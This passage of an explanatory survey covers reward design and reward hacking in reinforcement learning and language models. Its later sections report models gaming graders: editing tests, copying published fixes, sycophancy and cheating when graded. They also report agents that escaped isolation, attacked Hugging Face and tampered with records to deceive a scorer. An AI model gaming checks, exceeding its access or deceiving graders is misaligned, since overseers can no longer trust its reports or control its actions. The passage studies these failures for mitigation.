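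The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] worked at γ = 0.8 and failed at γ = 0.99. In 1,000 further trials at each setting, agents averaged about 47 fed steps per episode at 0.8 and about 6 at 0.99.

This reward describes the task well. The agent loses 1 on nearly every step except when it eats, so the best policy is still to eat as often as possible. The failure may come from too much exploration. A steady penalty makes untried actions look better, as in Singh and colleagues' experiments. After discounting, a penalty of −1 on every step adds up to −5 at γ = 0.8 but −100 at γ = 0.99, so the agent can spend much of its training on neglected actions. The best reward at γ = 0.99 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5]. Its penalty also adds up to −5, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

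The winning reward is also just the task metric scaled down and shifted by a constant. A different reward, [−1.0, −1.0, 0.0, 1.0], came first at γ = 0.5. Booth and colleagues compared the best reward for one learner with the top three for another, and the best one was significantly better in 16 of 18 tests.

### 107 rewards and four algorithms

Training a neural network on this task took 3 to 11 minutes, too long to repeat for thousands of rewards, so Booth and colleagues compared algorithms on 107 rewards that participants in their observation study had written, all valid in the easier layouts. They trained agents on each reward with PPO, A2C, DDQN and Q-learning for 5,000 episodes.

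In one of the largest contrasts, under [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents averaged 46 fed steps per episode and A2C agents almost none. In 30 new runs of each, the averages were about 28 and 3. The gap shrank by nearly half, as the winner's curse predicts when a pair is selected for its large gap, but it was still too large for chance to explain.

Of the 107 rewards, the best for two of the four algorithms, PPO and A2C, was [0, 0, 1, 1], which is the task metric itself with no shaping.

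### How well the rankings agree

Booth and colleagues then ranked the rewards for each learner and measured how well the rankings agreed. They used Kendall's τ, which has the same formula as the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient but here compares rankings of rewards. Ignoring ties, τ is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 0.07 means that 53.5% of pairs keep their order and 46.5% reverse it, compared with the 50% expected by chance for each.

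| Change of learner | Rewards | τ | Pairs that keep their order |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ from 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| γ from 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 | 52% |
| γ from 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 | 55.5% |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 | 62.5% |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 | 56.5% |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 | 49.5% |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 | 48% |
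| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 | 47% |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 | 46% |

If we take the results at face value, knowing which of two rewards did better with DDQN doesn't help predict which will do better with PPO. The learning-rate result is perhaps the most worrying for practitioners, because they often change learning rates.

But noise also lowers these correlations. Suppose only one pair of rewards in ten differs by more than the variation between runs, and every such pair keeps its order. The order of the rest is random, so τ is about 0.1 even with no overfitting. The reported correlations don't include a useful baseline, the correlation between two batches of runs with the same learner and different seeds. With only 107 rewards, the comparison of algorithms could also have missed a weak positive correlation. The repeated trials establish that overfitting happens, but the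 rankings are weaker evidence of how often it does.

Some of the discount factors are also unusual, and few engineers would switch from 0.99 to 0.5. At γ = 0.5, food five steps away is worth 3% of its full reward, so the learner can hardly plan a trip across the grid.

The more serious limit is that all the results come from one gridworld with four reward numbers, none of which depends on the agent's position. This leaves less room for shaping, and so for overfitting, than a robot's fourteen terms would. But a few of a robot's terms may matter so much that they help any learner. Other work has found coefficients that suit many robot bodies, although it kept the learner the same.

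A designer can reduce the risk by testing each reward with several learners. Muslimani and colleagues did this to decide which reward in a pair was better. They trained three algorithms, each with six learning rates, three amounts of random exploration and ten seeds, for a total of 540 agents per reward. Training that many agents is feasible on a small grid but not on most robots. The three algorithms were also closely related, so a reward could do well on this test and still fail with PPO.

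### Tuning the reward and the learner together

If the best reward depends on the learner, tuning either one alone may miss the best combination. Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, using tasks closer to practice.

They first trained PPO on Lunar Lander, using a grid of 100 by 100 values for each pairing of one hyperparameter with one reward weight, and ten seeds at each point. The best weight for distance from the landing pad varied a lot with the hyperparameters. The best weight for velocity varied less, and the best weight for tilting hardly varied and was near zero. So some coefficients in the same reward function need retuning more than others.

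They then automatically searched over reward weights, hyperparameters or both, and trained ten new agents on every winning configuration. The scores are distance travelled for Humanoid and Ant, dirt removed from a table by a robot arm for Wipe (maximum 142), and landing time for Lunar Lander (lower is better).

| Task and algorithm | Default settings | Weights tuned | Hyperparameters tuned | Both tuned |
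|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, PPO | 4,196 | 4,464 | 4,826 | 5,433 |
| Humanoid, SAC | 3,273 | 5,284 | 4,881 | 6,033 |
| Ant, PPO | 6,785 | 6,706 | 8,111 | 8,049 |
| Wipe, SAC | 101 | 108 | 132 | 136 |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 273 | 287 | 265 | 234 |
| Lunar Lander, SAC | 208 | 175 | 194 | 177 |

Tuning both the reward and the hyperparameters helped most on Humanoid, where it beat the better result from tuning only one by 13% with PPO and 14% with SAC. On Ant, tuning the hyperparameters alone was enough. Tuning only the reward was not reliably better or worse than tuning only the hyperparameters, so a designer can't know in advance which to pick. This qualifies the earlier result from Faust and colleagues, whose reward search beat hyperparameter tuning on every task with SAC.

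The joint search had the same budget as the other searches, equivalent to 133 full training runs with PPO or 80 with SAC. This took 36 and 60 hours respectively for Humanoid, and 120 hours for Wipe. In nearly all the SAC experiments, the joint search caught up with the best single search after about a third of its budget.

Dierkes and colleagues show that rewards and learners interact, but they don't measure how badly a tuned reward fails when the learner changes, because they didn't train SAC on weights tuned for PPO. Their searches also kept the task objective fixed and changed only the shaped reward, which Knox would allow.

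### When the learner gets better

The Hungry Thirsty experiments mostly concern a learner that gets too little help from a reward. A more capable learner can instead fail by finding an unintended, high-return behaviour that the old one missed. In the training environment, this risk arises only when the reward's best policy is wrong. Such a reward may seem fine just because the current learner hasn't found that policy.

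In the main early study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulations: road traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. Their main measure of capability was network size, which they varied by two to four orders of magnitude. In some cases they also varied training time, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations.

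Five proxies lowered the true reward as networks grew, and in four of those cases the drop was sudden. In the clearest example, a car had to merge onto a highway, and the reward was average speed, a proxy for short journeys. Small networks learned to merge, but larger ones stopped the car on the ramp so that it never slowed the traffic.

A hypothetical example shows why stopping the merging car earns more reward. Suppose 19 cars on the highway drive at 30 metres per second when nobody merges, and all 20 cars drive at 27 after a merge. Stopping the merging car gives an average speed of 19 × 30 / 20 = 28.5, which is higher than 27, but that car never finishes its journey. The proxy has this flaw whatever the size of the learner's network, but a designer who tests only small networks would see cars merging normally.

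Comparing the proxy with the true reward on recorded runs would not have given much warning either. In most cases the two were clearly positively correlated, even when larger networks exploited the difference between them.

Wrong weights led to declines in the true reward less often than wrong choices of what to measure. The true reward fell as networks grew for one of the four proxies that only had wrong weights, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong quantity or too small an area. Wrong weights aren't necessarily safe, though. In Riverraid, a proxy with too small a penalty for jerky movement didn't lower the true reward as networks grew, but training on it for longer eventually did.

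Some of the declines also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin simulation, the larger network lowered the patient's medical risk, so many patients would prefer it. It counts as worse only because the true reward is the cost of treatment.

### Newer tests with language models

The networks in that study are tiny by current standards, and recent tests with language models have given conflicting results on the effect of size. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) trained models to write programs, using an incomplete set of tests as the reward. They counted a program as a hack if it passed nearly all of those tests but almost none of the complete set. With the same reward and training budget, the share of hacks was 8% at 1.5 billion parameters, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. The model family mattered much less,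 with three families of 7 to 8 billion parameters ending between 45% and 50%.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite trend. Their models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones, but the reward depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. The hacking rate fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. But even at 32 billion, another language model, acting as judge, rated 54.9% of the answers worse than those from before reinforcement learning.

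One possible explanation is that a larger model is better both at the task and at finding exploits. Any model can refuse a question, so extra ability mostly helped with the real task in Yao and colleagues' setting. Exploiting the programming tests takes some skill, which the smallest model may have lacked. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) supports part of this account. One small model kept solving easier problems legitimately, while another, which had a lower rate of correct solutions, went back to hacking. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions counted towards each training update, both models returned to hacking sooner.

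The effect of the training algorithm also depends on model size. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave models 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. At 2 billion parameters, training with DAPO produced a hacking rate of 67.2%, well above GRPO's. At 8 billion, DAPO's rate was 45.5%, the lowest of the three algorithms tested. A developer who chose an algorithm by testing on a small model to save money could pick the wrong one for the large model.

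The ranking of the rewards was more stable. A reward that also compared answers with a reference produced less hacking than the form-only reward at 2, 4 and 32 billion parameters. In Hungry Thirsty, the rankings were nearly random. The difference may be that these two rewards check different things, while the Hungry Thirsty rewards only weight the same things differently.

Evidence from already trained coding agents is less direct, because nobody trains them on the reward in question. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave such agents 30 large programming tasks, with some tests visible and others hidden. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden scores, but the gap never reached zero, and more rounds of search didn't reliably close it. The researchers call this gap reward hacking, but an honest attempt would also produce it if the program handled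 each feature separately and failed when features were combined.

### If the engineer only needs one learner

An engineer who ships one trained robot could argue that overfitting the reward to one learner doesn't matter. The customer receives a policy, not a reward function, so all that matters is how well the policy does on the task metric. On this view, tuning a reward for one learner is like tuning a learning rate for PPO, and nobody complains that such a learning rate is wrong for DDQN.

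This argument is good when the policy is finished and nobody will retrain it. It is weaker when the project continues, because training for longer already changes the learner. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained a language model on medical questions with a checklist as the reward. The model's true score, measured on separate, harder questions, peaked at 31.2% around step 240 of 600 and then declined, while the proxy kept rising. In a similar run on science questions, the true score fell 22 points from its peak. Beigi and colleagues saw a steeper collapse in their 14-billion-parameter model, from 49% around step 100 to 12% by the end. Anyone who judged those rewards at the peak and then kept training would have made the model worse.

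According to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), an algorithm's results often depend more on its hyperparameters than on its mathematics, and one well-known algorithm improved significantly when researchers replaced only its optimiser, the routine that updates the network. A software update that changes a default setting could therefore change the learner enough to require new reward coefficients.

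An engineer can catch such failures by measuring the task metric throughout training to see when to stop, and again after each change to see when to retune. This works if the metric is sound and easy to measure, as it is in Hungry Thirsty, where the computer counts fed steps. It is harder when the metric is a person's judgement of whether a robot walks safely. Retuning also takes work each time, and a search like Dierkes and colleagues' needs the equivalent of 80 to 133 training runs.

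Booth and colleagues recommend much the same split as Knox, and they treat the training reward as a kind of hyperparameter. The engineer can then retune it for each new learner, and researchers can use the unchanged task reward to compare algorithms trained on different rewards.

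## Does correcting the reward stop reward hacking?

Designers also change a reward when an unchanged learner finds an exploit. They add a penalty, adjust a weight or build a better judge, and train again. Sometimes that is enough. Reda and colleagues' walker, for instance, did far better with a smaller survival bonus. But a corrected reward is usually still a proxy, and the agent may exploit whatever error remains. A model that continues from earlier training may also keep habits it learned under the old reward.

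### A nearly correct reward is still hackable

Skalse and colleagues proved that a safe correction must meet a very strict condition. If an agent may act at random, a useful proxy reward is unhackable only when it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does.

The cleaning robot example shows why random choices matter. Cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen has a true reward of 1, 1.5 and 2 points respectively, but the proxy gives 1 point for each. This pair of rewards is unhackable if the robot always cleans the same rooms, but hackable if it can vary its choice from day to day. Cleaning only the kitchen earns 1 point per day under the proxy and 2 in true reward. Cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom one day in ten earns an average of 1.1 points per day under the proxy and 1.15 in true reward. Switching from the first policy to the second therefore raises the proxy reward by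 0.1 but lowers the true reward by 0.85.

Suppose the designer corrects the proxy's weights to 1, 1.5 and 1.9. The pair is still hackable. Cleaning only the kitchen now earns 1.9 but is truly worth 2, while cleaning the attic every day and the bedroom on 62% of days earns 1.93 and is truly worth 1.93. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy reward but loses 0.07 points of true reward. No switch that raises this proxy can lose more than 0.1, because the only error is 0.1 on the kitchen. Both the original and corrected proxies count as hackable under the theorem, although the correction removed most of the possible harm.

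The proof is short for agents that can pick a plan at random and stick to it. If a useful proxy were unhackable, one policy would be best under both rewards and another would be worst under both. Suppose a third policy has the same true reward as following the best policy 60% of the time and the worst 40%, but the same proxy reward as a 70:30 mixture. Then a 65:35 mixture has a higher true reward than the third policy but a lower proxy reward, so the pair is hackable. The pair is unhackable only if the two percentages match for every policy, and then the two rewards rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues reach the same conclusion, with a more technical argument, for agents that make a new random choice at every step.

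### What restricting the policies changes

Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum under the proxy, or only policies that almost always take one preferred action in each situation. These are two natural ways to exclude policies that training would never produce, but the theorem applies because both sets still leave room to adjust the action probabilities slightly in any direction.

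With a finite list of policies, however, as with the robot that always cleans the same rooms, a proxy can differ from the true reward without reversing any of its preferences, typically by turning some of them into ties. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the original theorem about finite lists. The corrected condition depends on visit counts, which record how often a policy takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. A useful proxy of this kind always exists unless the visit counts of all the policies lie on one straight line. In that case, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, in the reverse order or all equal, so no useful proxy can differ from the true reward.

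An unhackable proxy may not be easy to find. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1 point, a proxy that leaves out only the kitchen is unhackable for a robot with fixed choices. Leaving out the bedroom as well makes the proxy hackable, because it then scores the attic alone above the bedroom and kitchen together.

A designer who repairs a reward could accept a guarantee that covers fewer policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves one for two policies, the best policy under the repaired reward and a reference policy. Whichever of the two has the higher return under the repaired reward never has the lower true return. The guarantee doesn't cover the policies a learner passes through during training, but it does cover the comparison a designer makes before replacing an old controller.

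*Correlated Proxies* calls the original condition clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues concede much of this. Their definition takes into account any policy that earns little proxy reward and a great deal of true reward, even if no learner would find it. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They also say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. They conclude that developers have to limit either the policies an agent can reach or how hard it optimises the proxy, which developers of language models already had a coefficient to control.

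### The KL coefficient

Developers often train a language model on scores from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. To stop the first model from drifting too far, they may subtract a penalty:

reward = score − k × log(p/p₀)

Here p is the probability the model being trained gives its answer, p₀ is the probability the original model gave that answer, and k is the KL coefficient. If training has raised an answer's probability from 1% to 50%, the logarithm is 3.9, and a k of 0.1 lowers the reward by 0.39. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from the original.

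Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as that distance grows. Because human judgements were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then trained language models from the GPT-3 family on the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

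The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The slope of the curve is α − β log d − β, which is zero at d = exp(α/β − 1), so that is where true reward peaks. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, chosen for illustration, the peak is at e³, or about 20:

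| d | KL | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | 4.2 |
| 20.1 | 403 | 5.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 3.1 |
| 54.6 | 2,981 | 0 |

At d = 54.6, the model is no better than before training, though its proxy score may be the highest yet.

Gao and colleagues found that a larger KL coefficient didn't change this curve. The gold score still depended only on how far the model had moved, and the penalty just made training settle at a shorter distance, much like stopping it early. In the example, a coefficient that holds the model at a KL of 100 gives a true reward of 4.2, the same as an unpenalised run that stops there, and no coefficient gives more than 5.0. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, so a developer who watched only that score would have thought the penalty was helping. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their hyperparameters.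 They also noticed that PPO's limit on the size of each update seemed to reduce the problem more than the explicit penalty, though they didn't know why.

A search can exploit the proxy without any training. When the researchers had the model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score again rose and then fell, following d(α − βd). They chose that formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000.

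### Better reward models

Improving the proxy moved the peak in true reward but did not remove it. Gao and colleagues could keep α constant across proxy sizes and let β vary, and larger proxies gave better gold scores. In the example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from d = 20 to d = 55 and more than doubles its height, from 5.0 to 10.9, but the true reward still falls past the new peak. More data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

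The fall suggests that the proxy is systematically wrong about the kinds of answers that heavy training produces. Random error in the proxy can't explain it. Suppose the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then the true reward rises, on average, by half as much as the proxy, so it never declines as the proxy rises.

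The size of the model being trained mattered little here. Gold scores for models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, whereas in some simulated tasks there were sudden drops with larger networks.

Correcting one known error in the reward may not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same curve for methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. These methods can exploit people's preference for longer answers. In the paper's experiments, correcting for length changed the trade-off between distance and quality but didn't lessen the decline in quality, and may have made it worse. This length bias comes from the preference data, unlike GRPO's, which comes from the training algorithm.

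These formulas date from when models were much smaller, and newer work has revised them. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with up to 4 billion. Their law also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. But the gold standard in all these experiments is a model or an automated judge, so they measure how proxies fail to match a better judge, not how people would rate the answers.

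### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

Developers have described similar failures in products, where the reward combines many signals. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

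Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, which can happen when reward terms are added together. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.2 points higher. The candid answer's total is still 0.1 points higher with either new signal alone, but 0.1 points lower with both.

OpenAI's automated tests and its trials with a small number of users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the model. User approval was part of both the reward and the evidence for the release, so an error in one was likely to appear in the other, and a task metric can't reveal a flaw that it shares with the reward.

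OpenAI solved the immediate problem by changing the model's standing instructions and then restoring the previous version. This is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour, but weaker evidence that the rating signal was responsible, because the update made several changes at once. OpenAI's explanation was an early assessment and doesn't describe retraining the model with only that signal removed.

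### One reward and many goblins

OpenAI later traced another habit to a single reward signal, with better evidence. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

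The investigators compared answers to the same training problems with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, the reward for sounding nerdy tended to be higher for the answers with creature words. Knox and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for confirming a loophole.

The habit also spread to conversations where this reward had never applied. During training, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion with and without the nerdy instructions. OpenAI suspects a feedback loop in which developers reuse a model's answers as training examples, so a habit that one reward encouraged can spread to later models.

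OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words such as "goblin" out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words even more than its predecessor, although it never had the Nerdy personality. For that model, OpenAI added an instruction in its coding product to suppress them. Overusing these words does little harm, but the case shows that correcting a reward may come too late for a model that has already learned from its effects.

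### Hacking that spreads to other behaviour

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious kind of spread, in which models that learned to reward hack in production training also misbehaved in ways nobody had rewarded. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, a term from earlier work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects.

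*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* closely follows the Anthropic design outside a company's own training. The model first learns about possible hacks, either from its prompt or from documents added to its training. It then trains by reinforcement learning on programming problems. The researchers filter out the easy problems and deliberately leave the environment open to those hacks. They consider the design realistic because it changes ordinary training very little, and documents about reward hacking could easily end up in any model's training data.

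In Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (August 2026), Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude, named Hacker-Opus, on the worst training environments they could find. Before this training, the model never carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in their tests. Afterwards, it cheated on many tasks and carried out cyberattacks in a replica of the situation that led OpenAI's agents to attack the company Hugging Face.

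According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Hacker-Opus behaved no worse than the ordinary model when a task involved no hacking, benchmark or grading. It refused to help with a terrorist plot, for example, but would do such things if the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. The bad rewards seem to have taught it how to behave when it is being graded.

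*Inoculation prompting* is a remedy that leaves the faulty reward in place. Developers tell the model during training that the unwanted behaviour is acceptable or even requested, then drop that instruction afterwards. They hope the model will learn to hack when asked and not as a general habit. In a post on the method, Anthropic cites one study in which inoculation prompting prevented emergent misalignment and another in which it reduced reward hacking when used during reinforcement learning. Anthropic also notes that it is hard to predict which instruction will work and that longer training sometimes weakens the effect.

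### How often recent models hack

Most published rates come from tests of finished models. One common method is to set an impossible task, so that any apparent success must involve cheating. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of the system card (safety report) for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives these rates for two models:

| Impossible task | Instruction | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
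| Programming | No special instruction | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Programming | Told not to hack | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Neutral | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer's graphical interface | Told not to hack | 3.8% | 31.6% |

The newer model cheated less in every row. The instruction reduced cheating in three of the four comparisons, but Opus 4.6 cheated more on the computer tasks when told not to. An instruction doesn't change any reward, so where it helps, the model can evidently infer what the user wants and act on it.

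Reward hacking rates also vary widely between developers. Gray Swan, an AI security company, tested later models on 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports rates ranging from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself.

The lowest of these rates show that a capable model doesn't have to hack often, but better rewards may not be the reason, because the developers also differ in their data, their instructions and how much they train. Rates from different tests also aren't comparable. A model that hacks in four in ten attempts at an impossible task would probably hack far less often on ordinary work, where honest solutions exist.

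In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) suggests that models often see a hack as legitimate problem-solving rather than cheating. Thaman gave 13 models tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from information stored near the task. In 72% of the episodes with hacking, the model explicitly justified the hack in its written reasoning. But *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that agents also reason openly about fooling the grader, and sometimes mention an instruction not to cheat while ignoring it.

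### Agents that studied the scorer

The clearest example of interest in a grader is the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents on a benchmark that required each one to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a short code as proof. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

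METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal answers. They already knew how to produce the codes but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They therefore looked for ways to make cheating pass as honest work, including tampering with the records of what they had done. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had to rely heavily on often unreliable AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, but the agents' messages to one another support this account of their aims.

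Many of the agents that began looking for cheats had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so fixing the benchmark would have removed one reason to cheat. But METR understands that OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were worried about. The agents expected a stricter grader than the real one, and many responded by trying to deceive it. A stricter grader may therefore reduce simple cheating but also give a capable agent a reason to attack it.

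The incident happened in a test, so whatever led the agents to pursue a high score was present before the test began. Hacker-Opus makes earlier training on faulty tasks a plausible source, though nobody has shown that such training caused this attack.

### When the reward was right

Goal misgeneralisation is a rival explanation for some bad behaviour. Langosco and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still played competently but often ran past it to the end of the level, because it had learned to go right.

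The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for reaching the coin. Changing its size would not have helped, because running right and fetching the coin earn the same reward on every training level, whatever the coin is worth. The designer has to change the levels. If the coin is worth 10 and is somewhere else in one level out of ten, fetching it still earns 10 on average, while running right earns about 9, or more if the character sometimes hits the coin on the way.

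Alex Turner argues more broadly in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it, and that the trained agent needn't want reward or even have any concept of it. If he is right, a correct reward can still produce the wrong goal, and a faulty reward does no harm if the agent never comes across the exploit during training. For example, the CoastRunners boat could not have learned to circle if it had never entered the lagoon.

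*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward hacking itself. It attributes hacking less to imperfect rewards than to training updates that drift away from the directions in which the model would normally learn. It proposes confining updates to a set of trusted directions and leaving the reward unchanged. But updates can only move the model towards a hack if the hack earns reward, so both the drift and the faulty reward are part of the cause.

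A designer can often tell hacking from misgeneralisation by scoring the bad behaviour with the training reward, as in Ng's helicopter test. The circling boat outscores human players, so its reward was wrong, whereas the CoinRun agent that runs past the coin scores nothing, so its reward was fine. The reward for the Nerdy personality favoured mentions of goblins, and the habit then generalised outside that personality, where the reward didn't apply. Hacker-Opus similarly learned to cheat on tasks where cheating was rewarded and then cheated on other graded tasks. In these last two cases, a better reward would have prevented the model from learning the behaviour in the first place, but correcting the reward afterwards might not remove the behaviour everywhere it had spread.

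Turner's argument is hardest to apply to the agents that studied the scorer, because they plainly reasoned about how to get a passing score. He claims that agents don't necessarily seek reward, so some training could still teach them to. Training on many automatically graded tasks seems a likely way to do that.

### Repairs to graders and environments

Once someone identifies a hack, removing it can be easy. The language models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on a small track stepped on and off a single arrow tile, which nets 1 point every two steps. Subtracting 3 points for stepping back off an arrow would turn that gain into a loss of 2 points and leave the reward for driving laps unchanged. Çağatan and Zhao conclude that such failures follow from training capable models on proxy objectives, and that better exploration alone may not fix them. That is a reason to repair the reward in this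 case, since doing so requires only one term.

Many hacks in programming tasks require fixing the environment rather than the reward. For *From Rebound to Remedy*, researchers deliberately let a model edit the tests that graded its programs, then studied ways to reduce hacking by intervening inside the network. The paper notes that it is generally simpler to deny the agent permission to change the tests. That removes this exploit completely, however the reward is weighted.

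*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a related problem with Xiaomi's MiMo models. The models had to repair faults in real software projects and earned a reward if the project's tests passed. Some copied the published repair, which they could find on the network or in files left behind when engineers built the project with the correct repair in place. The tests were working, and changing the size of the reward for passing them would not have helped, because a copied repair passes too. Xiaomi prepared the environments more carefully, tried to break them before training, ran audits during training, and used data in an earlier stage of training that was meant to discourage hacking. Because Xiaomi combined these measures, it is hard to know how much each contributed.

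Yao and colleagues' experiments give cleaner evidence because they changed the reward itself. Hacking was lower at three model sizes when the reward also compared answers with a reference.

These repairs depend on someone finding the exploit first. Qi and colleagues say that reward hacking is very hard to eliminate when developers do large amounts of reinforcement learning, and they expect it to get harder as models become more capable. They recommend attacking training environments to find flaws, monitoring models during training, and using methods such as inoculation prompting to limit the damage from hacks that developers miss.
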